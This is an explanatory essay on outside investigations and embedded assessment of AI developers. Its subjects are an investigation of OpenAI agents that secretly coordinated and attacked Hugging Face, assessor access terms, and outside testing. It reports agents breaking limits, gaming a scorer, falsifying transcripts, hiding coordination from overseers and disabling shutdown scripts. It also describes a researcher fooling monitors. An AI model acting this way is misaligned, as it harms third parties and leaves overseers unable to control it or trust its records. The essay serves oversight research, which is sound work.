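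Other inquiries should copy this test. It worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so comparing them revealed gaps in either one. It would have worked even if OpenAI had chosen transcripts to hide something, though nothing suggests that it did. The remaining weakness is that OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, which it made on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system the board ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

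The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They relied on an OpenAI researcher's help to check that another 18.8 million entries stored alongside the messages contained no deliberate communication. They could question staff, whom they described as forthcoming. Neither of their two main datasets contained what OpenAI's employees had written to each other, where evidence of carelessness would most likely be.

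The investigators wrote much of the report outside OpenAI's offices. After their first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators' partial draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts. It evidently did not send the raw transcripts, because the investigators explain in several footnotes that they could not confirm a detail after leaving the building.

### What OpenAI could cut

The publication terms worked like this:

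1. METR and Redwood could always describe the general scope and terms of the engagement.
2. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public.
3. Where OpenAI cut something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would let readers know about the cut.
4. At the top of the report, the investigators would state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

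In the published statement, the investigators wrote that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI could remove a damaging fact, but it could not have this statement at the top unless the investigators were willing to sign it. Readers who saw a different statement would know that something important was missing, even if they didn't know what.

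The investigators' assurance covers only cuts to what they had written, and they could not have written about records OpenAI never showed them. Their conclusions also concerned seven questions, so a fact about the company's own mistakes might not have counted as important to those conclusions.

The statement doesn't cover the cuts mentioned in the text, and some of those might matter. OpenAI removed context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. The investigators noted this cut without saying whether the missing context was important. They also noted cuts to a passage on how often the agents' computers reset, but did not consider those material.

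Other cuts make the investigation harder to check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They also calculated that the resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity from the transcripts, but they considered this too high and settled on an estimate of 3% to 4%, for reasons that OpenAI redacted.

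Besides redaction, the company influenced the report by commenting on four drafts. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not publish the earlier drafts, so readers can't tell whether those changes made the report more accurate or just gentler.

### What the public learned

OpenAI revealed the message board on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Before that, even specialists poorly understood the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra admitted starting the investigation with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to get the answers to their tasks.

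METR found that the roughly 700 attackers were among about 1,200 agents that had used the board. OpenAI had meant to keep all of them isolated from one another. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When the attack grew rapidly on July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined.

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the automated scorer. About 60% were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the agents' own messages support the general finding.

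The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't submit answers calculated this way because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They broke into another company partly to get around this check, but OpenAI had not included it in its version of the test, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

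Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part or vetoed a particular step. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. This matters for any company that hopes its agents will report one another.

The attack also faded because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, including all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators. Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until July 13. The investigators could not identify why the agents stopped on July 12. METR's best guess is that some outside process shut them down, and it doesn't know what they would have achieved if they had kept going.

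Without the outside report, readers would have had much less of this in the agents' own words. A critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning verbatim, or of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI quoted some of the agents in a blog post the same day, but it chose those quotations itself.

### Weak points in the evidence

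Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators wrote that the job would have been completely infeasible in that time without the agents.

Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked a second one to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Other reviewing agents made more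 obvious mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. The investigators did not catch any reviewing agent lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

The obvious precaution would have been to repeat some of the analysis with a different developer's model, but the investigators did not make clear whether OpenAI would have permitted this. Sending raw transcripts to a competitor's servers would be a lot to ask of any company, but OpenAI could have run an openly available model on its own machines. More time would also have helped, because the investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts and had little time to read the results of three of them.

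Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they discovered the practice only on their second-to-last day and could not rule out subtler cases.

The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's own report. They did not see it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their inquiry. METR's report and OpenAI's came out on the same day and differ on at least one detail. METR wrote that an agent had found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the board. OpenAI gave the number as 14 and quoted the same line of the agent's reasoning, so both were clearly describing the same event. Perhaps the agent found two and then the others. The difference doesn't change either report's conclusions, but it would have been easy to resolve if either side had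 checked the other's facts.

Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than usual, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work and METR used data that OpenAI had supplied.

The most important unchecked claims are about training. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It said training had then reinforced the behaviour, which may have made the model likelier to try similar things in the test. OpenAI also believed that the agents' habit of contacting each other came from training in which they were supposed to cooperate. One of its researchers had suggested something similar to the investigators, but following it up was out of scope. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it reflects badly enough on the company that it doesn't look like an excuse.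 But other developers most need to know the cause, and this is still the company's own account of it.

### Was it independent?

OpenAI called the investigation independent, and the word also appears in the title of METR's report. Some online commenters objected, arguing that OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions and held the power to redact, and that it could decline to invite METR next time. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents.

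The investigators had conceded part of this in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and that they had been aware a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission was honest, and it is also the best evidence the critics have. METR's refusal of payment doesn't help much here, because it needs access from OpenAI.

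Another objection was that METR should have publicly withdrawn once it learned that it could not examine how the agents had started cooperating. Withdrawing would have made the restrictions more widely known, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account, without the figures on motives or the discovery that agents had tampered with their records. Publishing with the limits stated on the opening pages was probably the better choice, though it works only if people read those pages and don't treat the report as clearing the company.

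METR described OpenAI's sharing of data and staff time as "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of such incidents. In some respects it was, since OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they reported gaps and helped them show that its first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. A company mainly interested in favourable publicity could have accepted the first draft. But the precedent also includes the restrictions, and another developer could now offer two days and its own selection of transcripts and call the result an independent investigation.

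The investigators' findings can fairly be described as independent, but the investigators and OpenAI settled the questions and the final text together.

The inquiry also depended on employees willing to explain the data. After Korbak's dismissal, METR's next contact will probably be more guarded.

### How air-crash investigators get evidence

The NTSB can investigate without a company's invitation. Federal law allows its investigators to enter an accident site, inspect any related record and issue subpoenas. The agency decides what to investigate and how far back to go, and writes its own report. It can't fine anyone, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to resist its conclusions.

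The NTSB normally invites the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer to send technical staff to join its investigation, since few other people understand the aircraft as well. The companies may propose findings, but they may not send lawyers to represent them or release information about the investigation without permission. OpenAI's researchers gave METR much the same kind of help, but OpenAI also controlled what METR could publish.

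Both systems give trade secrets some protection. The NTSB can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, but it must normally notify the company first and give it a chance to comment. A manufacturer can therefore ask for a redaction, but the NTSB decides whether to make it, whereas OpenAI could make redactions itself.

The NTSB also withholds some evidence from the public. It usually posts its factual reports and supporting evidence in an online docket, but it does not release cockpit audio, a policy its chair, Jennifer Homendy, defended in WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* reports that the NTSB took the whole docket offline in May 2026 after people used published images of sound frequencies to reconstruct approximate cockpit recordings, including one from the crash of UPS flight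 2976. The episode somewhat supports OpenAI's caution about figures that look harmless, because outsiders may be able to work out more from them than the publisher expects.

METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI, faster than the NTSB, which usually issues a preliminary report on a major crash within about a month but often takes a year or more to finish the full report. An agency with the NTSB's powers over AI incidents would still have to withhold parts of the transcripts, such as working attack methods, but it would make those cuts itself. It could also have covered all the events, from the agents' activity in May to their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19.

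## Standing access for outside assessors

METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI began after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it ended when the report came out. An embedded assessor is inside the company before anything goes wrong, so it has time to learn what normal activity looks like, follow a model through training, and return to a question when new records appear.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for standing access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then the model may have been running inside the company for a long time, and testing it reveals little about whether the company's monitors work or how staff respond to an alert. Apollo has an interest here because it wants to be an embedded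 assessor, but the July attack supports its argument. Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

Standing access depends on a contract, which is its weakness. The assessor has no legal power to demand a document, and the company can let the agreement lapse.

### Promises and agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On September 12 Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

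Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It makes much less sense when assessors find that staff ignored an alert, because the company can't patch that.

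Anthropic gave its first team of outside assessors access before OpenAI did. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access, including company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) described their access to internal tools as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports.

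Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is an odd choice given the independence test, because it and Anthropic announced a large business partnership in December 2025. A firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one partner, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

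OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

In all these arrangements the developer chose the assessor. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. METR relies on donors, whom it thanked in its *Progress Report* (2026). OpenAI gives Apollo tools and computing power for its tests. Goodfire's role is the most commercial of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion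 but Goodfire had declined.

The table sets out the other terms. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks.

| Assessor | What it may examine | What the developer may cut or delay | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Anthropic may require redactions but has no veto | METR may disclose that Anthropic made cuts and whether its findings depended on them |
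| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay | OpenAI's dispute procedure for embedded assessors applies |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain how the cuts affected its conclusions |
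| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, for monitoring and debugging training | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay | OpenAI's dispute procedure for embedded assessors applies |

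### How far OpenAI's access falls short

OpenAI's agreements give less than Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is an easy and useful protection, because a company that refuses a reasonable request has to expect readers to hear about it.

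The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. If the same terms had applied to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could not have published their findings about the research model behind most of it. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's full report, so somebody outside management will see the results. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public has no way to know what it does with them.

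METR has more freedom within a single training run, where it can set its own priorities, search the records and run experiments designed to bring out bad behaviour. The run is OpenAI's largest to date, so it is a sensible place to start, and OpenAI had excluded training from the summer inquiry. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

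In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal messaging, and the summer investigators didn't have it either.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

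OpenAI has reasonable grounds for requiring confirmation, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's work and a casual remark could be taken for an official finding. But the rule also gives the company a say over the very evidence that is missing from its documents. When OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, readers can't tell whether the employee was mistaken or the company found the statement embarrassing.

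OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, thought the company was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise".

Apollo has since said publicly that it considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on December 4. Apollo had set out to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would detect it. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".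 With that scope, Apollo could probably answer part of the question about training and very little of the one about internal use.

Still, outsiders know about this dispute, which arose within weeks of the start, because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions of its work. Apollo called that right essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### METR's report on four companies

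METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the largest report so far to come from privileged access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

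METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It ran its own tests, collected incidents that the companies had reported privately, and reviewed their monitoring systems. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task, or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

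METR came closest to embedded assessment when one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan the attack in its reasoning, which the monitors can read, and METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. An outsider testing a finished model could not have learned how easily the monitors could be defeated or how much access to an attacker's plans would help them.

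The report also shows the limits of a periodic check. METR studied the period from February 16 to March 16. OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' message board around May 26, a week after METR's report came out. METR had correctly warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months, but only someone who still had access inside the company could have seen the first signs.

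METR negotiated terms separately with each company. It wrote a private report for each one, the company decided which non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public version, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were left out without notice.

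Each company could also withdraw silently before it approved any of its information for the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found, and left.

### Conclusions without the evidence

In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company had published in August with redactions. METR's staff read the internal version. The review took place before the new access agreement, on much worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to base their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

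The section METR reviewed argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wrote that examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

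From that last statement, readers learn that people who had read both versions thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading the longer one, and a regulator has something specific to ask for. Anyone who had formed a view from the public report should now think somewhat less of the monitoring too, but can hardly tell how much less without knowing how many examples there were, how serious they were, or whether Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

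How much trust such a statement deserves also depends on what the company could have blocked. Anthropic had the power to block this review, which makes the review's criticism more credible. A favourable review on the same terms would have been less credible, because Anthropic could have kept an unfavourable one from readers. Anthropic gave up the veto a few days before this review came out, which makes future favourable findings about the company more believable.

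The next assessment had broader access, but Anthropic redacted more of its evidence. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build their successors may soon move faster than anyone can check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, especially here, because rivals would want to know how a company speeds up its research.

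METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a general statement that something is missing, because readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. A trustworthy summary may be enough when the evidence is clear, but other experts need to see ambiguous evidence themselves because they might reasonably interpret it differently.

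Even so, the access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. The public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was true, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower number. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's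 early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objected to relying on private judgement at all. Cotra, who took part in METR's summer investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to simply "verify" that a company is safe, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk and companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove false. If the evidence stays private, outside researchers can't develop those methods. This is a strong argument against treating an assessor's verdict as a certificate, but a weaker one against publishing such verdicts in the meantime, since the alternative is often the company's account alone.

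### Compliance reviews and cautious employees

An outside reviewer can also ask an easier question, which is whether the company follows its own rules. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed that an independent party check whether a developer is complying with its published safety framework. They worked through six design choices:

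- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer uses
- how the reviewer judges compliance
- what the company discloses afterwards
- how the findings affect decisions about developing and releasing models
- when the review takes place

They described a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each choice, so that a company could start small. They expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation.

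A compliance review suits withheld evidence better than a general risk assessment does. A competent reviewer can confirm that the company ran the test its framework requires before releasing the model, and can do so without publishing the test. But the result is only as good as the framework, and a company can easily comply with a vague one. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a reviewer who finds a breach may have found a violation of law. This makes the review more valuable to the public, but it may also make the company less willing to commission one.

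The assessor will often need employees to explain which tests were run and which existed only on paper. Employees have several reasons to hold back. They have signed confidentiality agreements and may not know whether the assessor's permission covers what they want to say. Much of their pay may be in company shares, which could lose value after a bad finding. They may not want to get colleagues they like into trouble. California's whistleblower laws also don't protect what they tell an assessor.

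The October dismissals at OpenAI give its engineers a further reason for caution. They know that the company chose who is on Apollo's approved list, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a real conversation with any engineer who isn't on it. These rules may exist to protect secrets, but they also make it very difficult to give Apollo a confidential tip.

OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing that they may answer an assessor's questions truthfully and that it will not punish them for it. Assessors could interview a random sample of people on a team, so that nobody has to volunteer and managers can't easily guess who revealed what.

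### Will assessors go easy on companies?

An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid harsh criticism. METR admitted this about its summer inquiry, and had admitted something similar in May. It wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its decision to let them withdraw silently, and had given it "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies, though customers and legislators might want those most.

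Gyges went further and argued that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its access. Amodei's comparison with banking makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal powers.

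METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it stood by its conclusions despite its need for good relationships, and its record since then gives that claim some support. In October it bluntly criticised Anthropic's report in a review that the company could have blocked. In November it told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and it questioned whether the company had already crossed one of its own thresholds. Apollo has been equally willing to criticise OpenAI during its pilot.

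But we can't tell from these examples what METR or Apollo left out. METR's admission suggests that needing access mostly affects smaller matters, such as whether it contests a cut or draws a comparison. Even small omissions matter, because regulators often ask for more after seeing a specific, embarrassing detail. The developer can also influence assessments without threatening anyone, by giving more work to its friendlier assessors. The assessors who remain would still look independent on paper.

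### Reducing the dependence on goodwill

Two California bills from 2025 proposed regulating the assessors. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct to the agency.

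SB 813 would give companies a reason to admit assessors that doesn't depend on goodwill, and the state could withdraw approval from a certifier that was too lenient. But certification would be voluntary, and a developer could shop around for the most lenient certifier, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The legal protection also makes a careless certificate worse than none, because an injured person might find it harder to win in court. AB 1405 would make it easier to identify and punish bad auditors, but it would not itself require any developer to hire an auditor. Neither bill addresses the main problem at OpenAI, where competent assessors already have some access but can't see enough.

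According to Anthropic, which signed it, the White House accord of September 29, 2026 includes a pledge by developers to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A promise made to the White House is harder to abandon than a chief executive's post, but a developer can "partner" with an assessor on almost any terms. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. He thought OpenAI might be right that the agreements fulfill the accord. If so, narrow access for a few weeks is enough to satisfy it.

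A stronger rule would specify what assessors can see and take the choice of assessor away from the company. A public body could appoint assessors for a fixed term and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that they wouldn't lose income or access by writing a harsh report. Developers would still need to redact some things, but assessors could appeal redactions to that body instead of to the company's executives. The closest existing measure is a common format for disclosing the terms assessors work under. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did the same, readers could at least compare how much each developer had let its assessors see.

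## Testing from outside and checking records that stay inside

Embedded assessors need the developer's permission, and few researchers will ever get it. But anyone with an account can test a released model. In black-box testing, the researcher chooses the inputs and studies the outputs, without seeing the model's internals or the developer's records. This doesn't require anyone to breach confidentiality or disclose internal documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and testers can easily repeat their queries.

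When a company won't release records, outsiders can try to check them on its premises. Some methods come from arms control, and others rely on cryptography.

### What outside tests have found

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether AI models would let someone switch them off. They gave 13 models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. A model could finish the problems only by disabling the shutdown script. In more than 100,000 trials, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script even when instructed not to interfere. The rate varied a lot with the wording of the instructions, and the highest for any model was 97%.

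Other researchers can repeat this experiment without asking the companies, which is its main strength. It provides weaker evidence of why the models acted as they did. OpenAI, for example, doesn't show customers its models' full written reasoning, so Palisade had to infer motives by varying the instructions.

The second test came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran cybersecurity evaluations involving real external systems from July 25 to 28, 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, in 10 of 122 evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). That is about 8% of evaluations, but the rate in ordinary use could be very different because the tests gave agents broad autonomy. The institute also has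 closer arrangements with both companies than most researchers do. Still, the result suggested that unsanctioned actions weren't limited to OpenAI's models, and it was public by August 5, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the June 27 alert.

Neither kind of test was likely to predict the Hugging Face attack. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that outsiders couldn't buy. OpenAI says its commercial set-up can make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. If so, someone testing the models that are on sale might need a hundred times as many runs to see the same number of attacks. A researcher who runs a test 300 times and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses.

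Running more tests on a model can't show what the company knew. A researcher who finds a flaw in October can't learn from the model whether the developer found it in June and released the model anyway.

### Why auditors want more than black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box testing with two stronger kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers records about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

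They argue that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so black-box testers must guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure, or briefly retrain the model to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if the company runs the model internally without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

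Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. But METR's summer inquiry supports their argument, because METR needed transcripts to establish the agents' motives. Casper and colleagues also suggested a compromise in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its weights.

As of early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had used black-box access and limited documentation. By autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntarily giving British and American government institutes deep access to their systems, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Embedded assessors followed in 2026. But this access is by invitation to a handful of organisations, and little has changed for most researchers. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent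 auditors typically get only the interface that any customer can buy, and rarely see training data or code.

### Terms of service and the fear of being sued

Many useful tests break the developer's terms of service. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which the terms usually forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined seven companies' policies and found that the leading developers' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws.

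The most common penalty is a ban. The authors knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator was plagiarising images. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees. Midjourney's bans also covered credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

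A company could also sue under federal computer-crime law, which allows civil claims for unauthorised access, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows claims against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear exactly how either law applies to tricking a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues cited OpenAI's argument, in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

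The uncertainty affects which research gets done. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder topics or sharing findings only with close contacts. The paper acknowledges that these discussions left out anyone too worried to start such research.

They proposed that companies offer a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. It has two parts:

- Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, treats their testing as authorised, and waives any conflicting terms of service.
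- Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offers an appeal, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies. The promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges, because it doesn't bind prosecutors.

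Criminals would claim to be researchers too. Under the proposal, a court can look at what someone did and withhold protection from anyone who broke the rules. That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide within hours whether to suspend a user who is asking about nerve gas. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

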